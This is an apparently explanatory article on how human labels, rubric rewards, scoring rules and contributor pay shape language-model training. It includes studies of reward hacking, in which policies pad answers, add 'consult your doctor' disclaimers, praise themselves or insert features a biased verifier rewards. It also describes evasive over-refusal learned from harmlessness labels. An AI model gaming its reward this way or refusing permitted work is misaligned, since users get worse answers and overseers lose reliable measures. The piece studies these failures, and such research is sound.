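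A flat "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful of two replies, so a model can score well by learning to recognise sensitive requests and refuse them. Some of the resulting models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful, or even talk the person out of it. But each choice a labeller made moved the conversation in a more harmful direction, so after the first exchange the data contained little guidance on how to reply well.

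The obvious alternative was to ask for the less harmful reply, but Bai and colleagues report that in early versions of the task, some contributors found it confusing to provoke harm and then reward the reply that avoided it, and often made errors. The researchers partly corrected the evasiveness by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They did not retrain the model on labels from a reworded question, so their explanation for the evasiveness is plausible but untested.

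A later change of wording gives some support to this. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, describes comparisons in which contributors had to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent reply to the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless. The harmlessness scores of a model trained only to be helpful and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless were much closer than in the earlier work. The researchers believe this was because the new instruction penalised evasion, which changed what contributors meant by a good harmless answer.

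### Whether more detailed instructions solve the problem

There is some evidence that better instructions would help. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), contributors agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave a single judgement. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and they also agreed more often with the researchers. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, several examples and trained contributors to reduce, but not remove, the influence of general impressions.

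But agreement also rises when everyone follows the same mistaken instruction. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, which Ouyang and colleagues published in part, let contributors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness only if one answer was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine. The headache question is medical, so if a long reply that sends the user to a doctor seems even slightly safer than the two-sentence answer, every conscientious contributor should choose it, however much more useful the short one is. Vaguer instructions might have let some of them choose the short answer.

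How much a shared mistake matters depends partly on what the developer wants from contributors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between asking people to extend the designers' own judgement to more cases and asking them for independent evidence. It places InstructGPT in the first group because the InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Detailed instructions suit the first purpose, but they pass on the designers' mistakes along with their intentions. When the developer wants independent evidence, the same detail can keep contributors from supplying what the designers don't already know. No wording can recover a preference that a contributor doesn't hold, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, consider this problem common for judgements about values.

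Extra detail can narrow the data as well. Parmar and colleagues found that in five of their datasets, all with relatively long lists of examples, the dominant pattern was more common in the contributors' questions than in the examples. They recommend showing each contributor a different random sample from a growing and varied pool of examples. Demanding instructions can also tire people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants to calculate how far each route fell short of the best possible play, but the training no longer shifted their choices when they moved to an unfamiliar game. These participants also reported more difficulty concentrating than those taught a simpler calculation.

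Another way to standardise the work is to ask contributors to correct labels suggested by an AI system. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), contributors had a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors, while sceptics corrected too much but were more accurate overall. A wrong suggestion can therefore lead many contributors to make an error they would not have made on their own.

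If a developer replaces the contributors with a language model, every label comes from the same reading of the instructions. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) warns that a model may give the same labels each time it repeats a task but different labels when researchers switch to an equally defensible task design. Discarding labels with low stated confidence does not replace comparing designs, because the model's stated confidence follows its own consistency more closely than its agreement with outside labels. Comparing two designs can show that the labels depend on the wording, but not how much they would change across all the other reasonable wordings.

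## How rubrics reward the wrong qualities

A rubric replaces the single question "which answer is better?" with a list of narrower ones, so a confident tone or a good first impression should have less influence on the score. But someone still has to choose and weight the questions. Training then reinforces whatever raises the total score, whether or not the contributor intended to reward it.

Mahmoud and colleagues give a common formula for turning a rubric into a reward. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something a good answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verifier sets g to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

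R = [sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / [sum of |w| over all criteria]

An answer's score is the combined weight of the desirable things it does and the undesirable things it avoids, divided by the total weight of all items in the rubric.

Suppose the headache question has a longer rubric, with ten criteria of equal weight. Nine name things to include, and the tenth is "contains no false claims". A padded answer meets eight of the nine but falsely says that ibuprofen is safe for people with stomach ulcers, so it scores 0.8. A short, correct answer meets five of the nine and the tenth, so it scores 0.6. Training would push towards the padded answer even if the verifier never made a mistake.

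The padded answer meets three more inclusion criteria than the short answer, so the short answer would win only if the false-claim criterion had a weight of more than three. Even then, the penalty applies only once, so an answer that already contains one false claim loses nothing by adding a second.

HealthBench's usual score subtracts penalty points from the points earned and divides by the positive points alone. The padded answer still scores higher, with 7/9 against 5/9 for the short one. For any one question, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale, so they rank the answers identically. Group relative policy optimisation standardises the rewards for each question, so it would compute the same advantages from either formula.

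The padded answer wins because the rubric gives too little weight to part of the target. A policy can also gain reward when the verifier misapplies a sound rubric, for example by accepting an answer that gives the daily limit of only one drug when the criterion asks for both. A more accurate verifier would correct that error, but it could not make up for a missing criterion about length.

### When the verifier misapplies a criterion

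To separate these two failures, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with different verifiers, then had other models judge the results with and without the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, each question with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

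On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% of both. Most of the weak verifier's errors were giving credit that the panel refused. In science, this happened in 19.8% of its verdicts, while only 4.4% refused credit that the panel gave.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 questions and identified the criteria that its verifier had begun to credit since the last test. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 100 points and the whole panel rejects 40 points' worth, the rate is 40%. The measure is cautious because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

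With the weak verifier, the share of newly earned credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. This share could rise without the policy getting worse, if genuine improvements ran out while the verifier's errors continued as before. But two other measures rose and then fell. The panel's average score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 midway through training and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak verifier's scores kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in exploitation, so the main policy's small size doesn't explain it.

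With the strong verifier, the rate stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. The policy's final score on HealthBench was 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues then used language models to describe and sort 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. The examples in this table apply their categories to the headache question.

| What the verifier did | Share of cases | Example |
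|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion that asks for several things | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the daily limits of both drugs, and the answer gives only paracetamol's |
| Credited something the answer never states | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the drugs can be combined, and the answer says only that they can |
| Accepted a related or vaguer point in place of the one required | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the eight-tablet limit, and the answer says "don't take too many" |

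The verifiers made these errors even though they were instructed to give credit only when an answer met every part of a criterion. The weak verifier made about seven times as many as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A contributor who packs several requirements into one criterion therefore makes undeserved credit possible with either verifier, and much more likely with the weak one.

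The two verifiers look more alike on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts on a separate set of answers, using a 100-point accuracy measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong verifier scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members, and the weak one scored 76.3. Training makes the answers that benefit from a verifier's errors more common, so a test on ordinary answers can understate how often the verifier will err during training. A developer who saw only these scores might reasonably accept a loss of four points for a much cheaper verifier.

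When the researchers put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel gave its medical answers an average score of 0.75. The policy trained with the weak verifier answered without seeing the rubric and never scored above about 0.38. The untrained model could already meet most criteria when it was shown them, which suggests that much of what the policy learned from rubric training was to predict the criteria.

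The researchers used this to develop a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it stopped narrowing at about the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak verifier's own scores gave no such warning.

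### What happens when researchers plant a bias

Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that their verifiers already made, which makes it hard to trace a result to any one error. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced errors deliberately. One judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against its rubric. A second judge added half a point if the answer contained a particular feature unrelated to the task. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum and tracked the first judge's score separately.

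They tested four features: certain words, polite or reassuring closing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. They planted each feature in training on HealthBench questions and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks with detailed instructions. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the rewarded score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The table gives the training step at which this began and the policy's final score on a related benchmark. Policies trained on HealthBench questions were scored on HealthBench itself, and those trained on VerInstruct were scored on IFBench, which tests instruction-following.

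| Training data | Planted preference | Exploitation began | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Untrained model | – | 42.8 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Polite closing | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Untrained model | – | 31.7 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
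| VerInstruct | Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |

Only the bonus differed between runs on the same data, so this is stronger evidence of cause than Mahmoud and colleagues could offer. Whenever the policy exploited a planted preference, it lost some or all of the benefit of training, and in four of the six cases it ended up worse than the untrained model. Self-praise took the longest to appear on both datasets but did the most damage.

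How soon exploitation began depended partly on whether good answers already tended to contain the feature. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when a feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.02 for polite closings, which rose sharply at step 68, and 0.57 for self-praise, which rose sharply at step 460. This is probably because ordinary training on good answers also reinforces the features that usually accompany them, so the bonus adds to an existing trend. A preference for a feature that often accompanies quality, such as length or a courteous tone, is therefore more dangerous than a preference for something odd.

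A verifier's bias can also have no effect for a long time. In group-based training, a bonus changes the advantages only if some of the answers to a question earn it and others don't, so a feature the policy almost never produces goes unrewarded. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why the policy didn't exploit the bias in the other two combinations (polite closings on instruction tasks and a fixed format in medical answers). A short run without exploitation therefore doesn't show that the verifier is unbiased.

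Half a point is a large bonus on a one-point scale, and most natural biases are probably smaller. When the researchers reduced the bonus for certain words on HealthBench to 0.3, exploitation began at step 133 instead of step 91. The experiments used only one small policy, and the "clean" score came from a language model with its own biases. In a check of 24 training steps, that score differed from marks given by two of the researchers by 0.095 on average.

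### When the rubric leaves something out

Better verification can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong verifier, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

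The rubric-free judges also rated individual qualities from 1 to 7. During training, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but conciseness fell from 5.7 to 2.8, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8, and factual correctness by almost a point, to 4.0. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

To see why, the researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can meet most of those by adding "consult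 your doctor" to every answer.

Rubric writers easily create this imbalance because they can list the facts that belong in an answer about ibuprofen, but not every false, irrelevant or misleading thing that might appear in one. A single criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers much of this, but it is only one item among many, and the verifier has to check every claim in the answer to apply it.

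The extra errors seem to have come from the policy writing longer answers, not from a general loss of accuracy. When the researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria also contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). But the *share* of claims that were false had almost no relationship with the number of inclusion criteria met (−0.01). Someone who reads the whole answer still sees more false statements, which matters if one of them gives a wrong dose.

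The 78.4% figure depends partly on the wording of the judges' task. Their instructions were to pay special attention to facts and to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. Judges told to focus most on missing warnings might have rated the trained policy more favourably.

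The contrast was much weaker when the researchers tested the same two models on HealthBench questions. Without a rubric, the judges' overall rating fell by 0.24 points after training, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the smaller drop is consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. The different questions are a more likely explanation, because the trained model had not trained on those rubrics and these judges did not see them.

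The link between the 90.2% and the loss of quality therefore remains a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues could have tested whether it is causal by changing the balance of the weights and retraining, or by hiding a random part of each rubric during training, but they did neither. They also ran each training setting only once and took most of their rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that software generates from reference answers, so rubrics written by careful experts might do better. The same three language models judged with and without rubrics, and they may miss some of the same flaws as the verifiers.

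A stronger verifier reduced the harm. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier and by 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 respectively. But even the science model trained with the strong verifier won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model when they were judged without a rubric.

### How much rubrics help

The same experiments also provide evidence that rubric training works. The medical policy trained with the strong verifier gained about ten percentage points on HealthBench, and the one trained with the weak verifier still finished six points above where it started. The training did not use HealthBench's questions or physician-written criteria, so the gains can't come from learning the quirks of a single dataset.

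Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. Without a planted bias, this raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training on instruction-following tasks produced a smaller gain, from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench. These gains largely did not carry over to other tests. Both trained models scored slightly lower than the untrained model on the writing test WritingBench. On Arena-Hard, a general test, one gained 0.3 points and the other lost 1.8.

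The contents of a rubric also measurably affect results. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the policy did best on HealthBench when a model with access to reference answers wrote the rubrics, and slightly worse when people wrote them. Expert authorship alone therefore did not guarantee a better result, while access to a good answer seems to have helped.

HealthBench is itself a rubric test, and about three-quarters of its weight rewards inclusion, so some of these gains may come from the same tendency towards completeness that the rubric-free judges disliked. Completeness still matters in medicine. A reply about chest pain that never mentions emergency care has failed, however concise it is, and a rubric can directly teach a policy to include that advice. The problem starts when the policy has learned to include the important items and training still rewards it for adding more. The health assistant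 would reach that point early because its target includes brevity.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Answer keys also usually omit credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose someone asks the health assistant for the daily limit of an unusual medicine, and the policy has a 20% chance of getting it right. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess scores 0.2 on average. Guessing beats abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a policy maximizes its expected score by never abstaining.

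A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the policy is right with probability p, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

A developer can make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t by setting the penalty for a wrong answer, L, to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Giving t points for "I don't know", with no penalty for errors, produces the same threshold.

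Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models still make confident false statements after post-training. They argue that the errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. It can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from any pattern, so it will often produce a plausible wrong one. Later training could teach it to abstain, but most tests reward a guess. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and they think that even there "I don't know" might score lower than a passable answer containing false claims.

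The same arithmetic applies to each claim in a longer answer. In the ten-criterion rubric for the headache question, a doubtful claim adds one point if it is right and meets a criterion, and subtracts one if it is false. Including it raises the expected score when it is more than 50% likely to be right. But the answer can lose that point only once, so after one false claim, any further claim with some chance of meeting a criterion raises the expected score. If the rubric has no criterion for false claims, this applies to every claim in the answer.

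Benchmarks don't train a model directly, but developers use them to choose between models and methods. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested how the scoring rule would affect such a choice. They put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, then applied a simple safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers conflict. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the share of questions they answered correctly, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point for each error, the safeguard improved every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

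The researchers recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they are heavily penalised. When the prompt offered 0.75 or 0.9 of a point for abstaining, which sets the same thresholds as penalties of 3 and 9 points, the models abstained more often. But on the matching penalty scale, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to answer nothing. A model also has to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right, and a better scoring rule doesn't give it that ability. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident an answer should be, and that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess". For the health assistant, the best reply is often a question, such as "Which cold remedy have you taken?"

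These tests compared ways of scoring finished models, so they don't show that right-or-wrong rewards made the models overconfident. Experiments that change the training reward come closer to showing this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

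*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that gave full credit for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. By the formula above, that sets the threshold at 100%, and a model could earn full credit by never answering. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, still answered some questions, so something besides this reward must have kept it answering. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, it abstained on 55.2% of questions and answered 40.2% of the rest correctly, up from 22.3% before training. It therefore answered about 18% of all the questions correctly, against roughly 22% for the original model, which rarely abstained. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank the trained model lower, although it gave far fewer wrong answers.

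## How pay and selection rules shape what contributors submit

Scoring rules influence contributors as well as models. A developer who buys labels wants them to be accurate, but accuracy takes effort from the contributor, and the developer can pay only for what someone can check. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal (here the developer) hires an agent (the contributor) but cannot see how hard the agent works.

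Suppose a contributor earns a fixed fee for a batch of comparisons, plus a bonus if the batch passes a check. Careful work takes an extra half-hour, which the contributor values at $9. Careful batches pass 95% of the time and hurried ones 50%. Care therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by 45 percentage points, so it is worth the extra time only if the bonus exceeds $20. If the check is so lax that 80% of hurried batches pass, the bonus has to exceed $60.

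### When pay follows only part of the work

Labelling involves several kinds of effort, and some are much easier to measure than others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed such jobs in 1991. When a worker must divide time and attention between tasks, a stronger reward for the measured task means the worker gives up more by spending time on the others, and so neglects them. An employer can sometimes do better by paying a flat wage than by offering a bonus for the part that is easy to measure.

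A developer who pays $2 per comparison rewards speed. A contributor who checks every dose might finish six comparisons an hour and earn $12, while one who reads only the opening paragraphs might finish 20 and earn $40. The faster contributor never checks the doses, so a long reply with a wrong dose in its fifth paragraph regularly beats a short, correct one. A tight time limit can have the same effect on contributors paid by the hour.

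A bonus for agreeing with reviewers rewards contributors for predicting what the reviewers will choose. Suppose a contributor prefers the shorter of two answers about ibuprofen but has noticed that reviewers pick the longer one 75% of the time. An honest choice would earn the bonus only 25% of the time, so the contributor has a reason to choose the longer answer. The reviewers' preference for length then spreads to the labels of people who don't share it.

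### Hidden check questions

Many buyers mix *golden questions* into the work, which are items with known answers that contributors can't easily tell apart from the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) use the principal-agent model to study how well such checks work for preference labels.

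In one version of the model, a contributor properly considers a share θ of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. If attentive people would choose the first answer with probability p, this contributor chooses it with probability θp + (1 − θ)/2. The company first announces a contract, such as a base wage plus a bonus for doing well enough on the golden questions. The contributor then picks the θ that best balances pay against effort.

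If contributors never changed their behaviour, a company could avoid almost all pass/fail mistakes by adding more golden questions. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a contributor gets 90% of such questions right on average. This person would fail by chance about 3.3% of the time with 25 questions, but only 0.08% of the time with 100.

A contributor who is nearly certain to pass has a reason to ease off. With 100 golden questions, someone whose accuracy slips to 86% still fails only 3.6% of the time, about as often as someone with 90% accuracy fails with 25 questions. As the test becomes more precise, contributors can let their accuracy fall closer to the pass mark, where luck again decides some of the results. The company can raise the pass mark, but it then has to adjust the pay as well.

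Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when a company designs a bonus contract to obtain the effort it wants, the uncertainty about who earns the bonus shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 to 100 golden questions divides that uncertainty by about 2.4. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that a company does better if pay rises steadily with measured quality. The company's loss from being unable to see effort directly then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so going from 25 to 100 golden questions divides it by four. No other type of contract improves on that rate.

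These results apply to contributors who dislike risk, know the pay rule and can adjust their effort by small amounts. The company's loss shrinks slowly as the company adds checks because contributors can reduce their effort slightly. If they could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, the loss would shrink exponentially.

The theory also suggests that golden questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. If attentive people split evenly on a question, their answers can't be used to tell who is guessing. Liu, Cai and colleagues pick candidates by running an existing reward model on the unlabelled comparisons and keeping those with the most confident predictions. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where its predictions were most confident.

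The experiment tested the golden questions against a common survey check that tells people which option to select ("Please select the first option"), using 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online study platform. For each kind of check, people who passed every one were compared with people who failed at least one, based on their accuracy on the remaining comparisons. The gap was larger with the golden questions, so they were better at identifying careful contributors. Because the experiment only compared two kinds of check, it doesn't show how much a bonus would improve anyone's work.

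Choosing golden questions with a reward model may also fail to catch contributors who always pick the longer answer. If the model has learned to score long answers higher, the longer answer may win in many of its most certain comparisons. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts filter the candidate questions, which would help if the experts looked for this pattern.

The coin-flipping model allows only for random noise, so it doesn't cover a contributor who always picks the longer answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether contributors are consistent with themselves, since many comparisons have no correct answer to check against. That would catch someone who answers at random but miss someone who always picks the longer answer, because that person is consistent.

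### Contributors who use language models

Using a chatbot is a more tempting shortcut than flipping a coin because its answers look careful. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how many contributors use one. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1 to summarise a medical abstract. A classifier trained on older human summaries and on ChatGPT summaries attributed 33–46% of the 46 new summaries to a language model, depending on the threshold used. The sample was tiny, and chatbots summarise text easily, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

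*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, based on fieldwork later in 2023, tested ways to discourage workers from using language models. The researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of a summarising task. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a language model. The figure fell to 15.9% when they told workers not to use one and showed the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy the text. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" made no significant difference. Of the 31 workers whose behaviour most clearly pointed to a language model, only 11 admitted using one. Telling workers not to use a language model also had a drawback, as their summaries kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

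The platform used to recruit contributors can affect what they submit more than the rules do. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about privacy and drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They suspected 83.7% of Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model for at least one written answer, compared with 8% on Prolific. When they asked Prolific participants to avoid AI, they found no use.

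On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin also tried blocking copy and paste, but this did not give participants a reason to do the work. At least 27.5% of them still appeared to use a language model. Useless answers also became common, with 29.4% of participants giving replies such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

Other estimates for Mechanical Turk are much lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of the platform's responses. The study found no comparable problem elsewhere. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have had help with a single written answer, which may explain part of the difference. They also could not confirm their suspicions. AI agents that can operate a web browser became widely available only after their fieldwork, so current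 rates may differ.

These studies examined surveys and summaries, so they can't show how much training data comes from chatbots. Companies that buy training data may screen contributors more closely, but they may also ask for longer and harder answers, which makes a chatbot more useful to contributors. Researchers who collect written answers have no standard defence against chatbot use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of the researchers surveyed had noticed language-model use in their own studies. Most had expected it, but only five had used automated detectors, and just over half excluded the affected answers.

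There is less evidence on how working conditions affect the data. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a worker on the labelling platform Outlier who complained of people who "tried to cheat and scam the system", but this is one person's impression and doesn't show how common cheating is. Xu and Malkin doubled the length of their survey while keeping hourly pay the same. Suspected AI use was 2% in the long version and 8% in the short one, a difference that could easily be chance. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a trial with about 3,000 participants, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, due to finish on 31 December 2026.

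### Why fluent, similar answers are a systematic error

Text from a chatbot can be better than what a contributor would have written alone. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, summaries that a classifier attributed to a language model kept 40.1% of the key terms in the original abstract, compared with 31.2% for the other summaries. But they were also more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1%.

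Xu and Malkin found the same similarity, and it changed the apparent results of their survey. When they asked how drone operators should handle personal data, 29.6% of the answers they believed to be human asked for deletion, compared with 11.1% of the suspected chatbot answers. They also asked whom people would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants suspected of using a language model, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist.

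A developer who collects many answers hopes that contributors will make different mistakes. In the earlier example, five independent contributors each erred 20% of the time, but their majority was wrong only 5.8% of the time. If three of them start copying from the same chatbot, which errs on 10% of items, each of the three becomes more accurate. But together they decide every vote, so the majority is now wrong 10% of the time.

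Copied demonstrations affect a model more directly. If most contributors use the same chatbot to write answers for the health assistant, the assistant learns that chatbot's habits, such as ending every reply with advice to see a doctor, instead of the human judgement the developer paid for.

### Paying for informative agreement

*Peer prediction* is a way to pay for effort when nobody knows the right answers. It compares each contributor's reports with another's, but it does not pay for agreement alone, because that could pay careless contributors more than careful ones. Suppose 80% of the health assistant's answers are safe. Two people who mark everything "safe" without reading agree every time, while two careful people who are each right 90% of the time agree on only 82% of the answers.

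One solution, which Dasgupta and Ghosh developed in 2013, is to subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. The buyer measures how often two people's labels match on the same answer, then subtracts how often they match on different answers. The pair who always say "safe" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero. The careful pair each say "safe" 74% of the time, so their labels for different answers match about 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). Their labels for the same answer match 82% of the time, so they score 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20. This score pays them for information about the particular answer they are labelling.

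The method works if the true label is the only thing that makes two people's reports agree. A shortcut that both can see breaks this condition. Suppose half of the assistant's answers end with "ask your pharmacist", and two contributors mark exactly those answers as safe. They agree on every shared answer, and their labels match half the time when compared across different answers, so they score 0.50. That is more than twice the careful pair's score, for much less work. In this example, the shortcut pays better whenever the phrase appears in about 12% to 88% of the answers.

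Two people who paste each item into the same chatbot have the same advantage, because they both see its verdict, which varies from item to item. They don't need to know each other or agree on a plan. The buyer can reduce the advantage by adding golden questions on which the likely shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a reply that recommends a pharmacist but doubles the dose. To write these questions, someone has to know the right answer and guess which shortcut people are using.

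### Humanity's Last Exam

Pay rules affect the work people do, and buyers also decide which submissions to keep. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. Because it is a test set, its errors distort measurements of models but don't directly affect their training. Its organisers published their rules in unusual detail, and outsiders have since checked many of the answers.

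*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Several leading models had to try each question before it could go to human reviewers. All of them had to fail an exact-answer question, but one could get a multiple-choice question right. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this stage.

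Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions in two rounds, but the organisers did not expect them to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A question that the best models get wrong will probably take an expert longer than that to check, so a wrong answer key could pass review.

The filter favours wrong keys even if every contributor is honest. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5%) have a wrong key. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. They match the wrong key on only 5% of the 50 faulty questions, so 47.5 of those remain on average. The accepted set then has 237.5 questions, and 20% of them have wrong keys. If e is the share of submitted keys that are wrong, s the share of sound questions that models solve, and m the share of wrong keys they happen to match, the share of accepted keys that are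 wrong is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

The problem grows as models improve, because they eliminate more of the sound questions and hardly any of the faulty ones. The other two figures stay at 5% in the table.

| Sound questions that models solve | Accepted keys that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 95% | 50% |

The same arithmetic applies to training data if a developer keeps only the problems that current models get wrong. The verifier then checks answers against keys with a far higher error rate than the contributors' original submissions had.

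In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) puts the number of these questions at 321. FutureHouse used an AI agent and independent experts, and found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert read the relevant US standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately.

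FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail, which it thought had encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers. The prizes may well have had that effect, but selecting questions that models failed could produce a high error rate without it. The audit can't distinguish between the two explanations.

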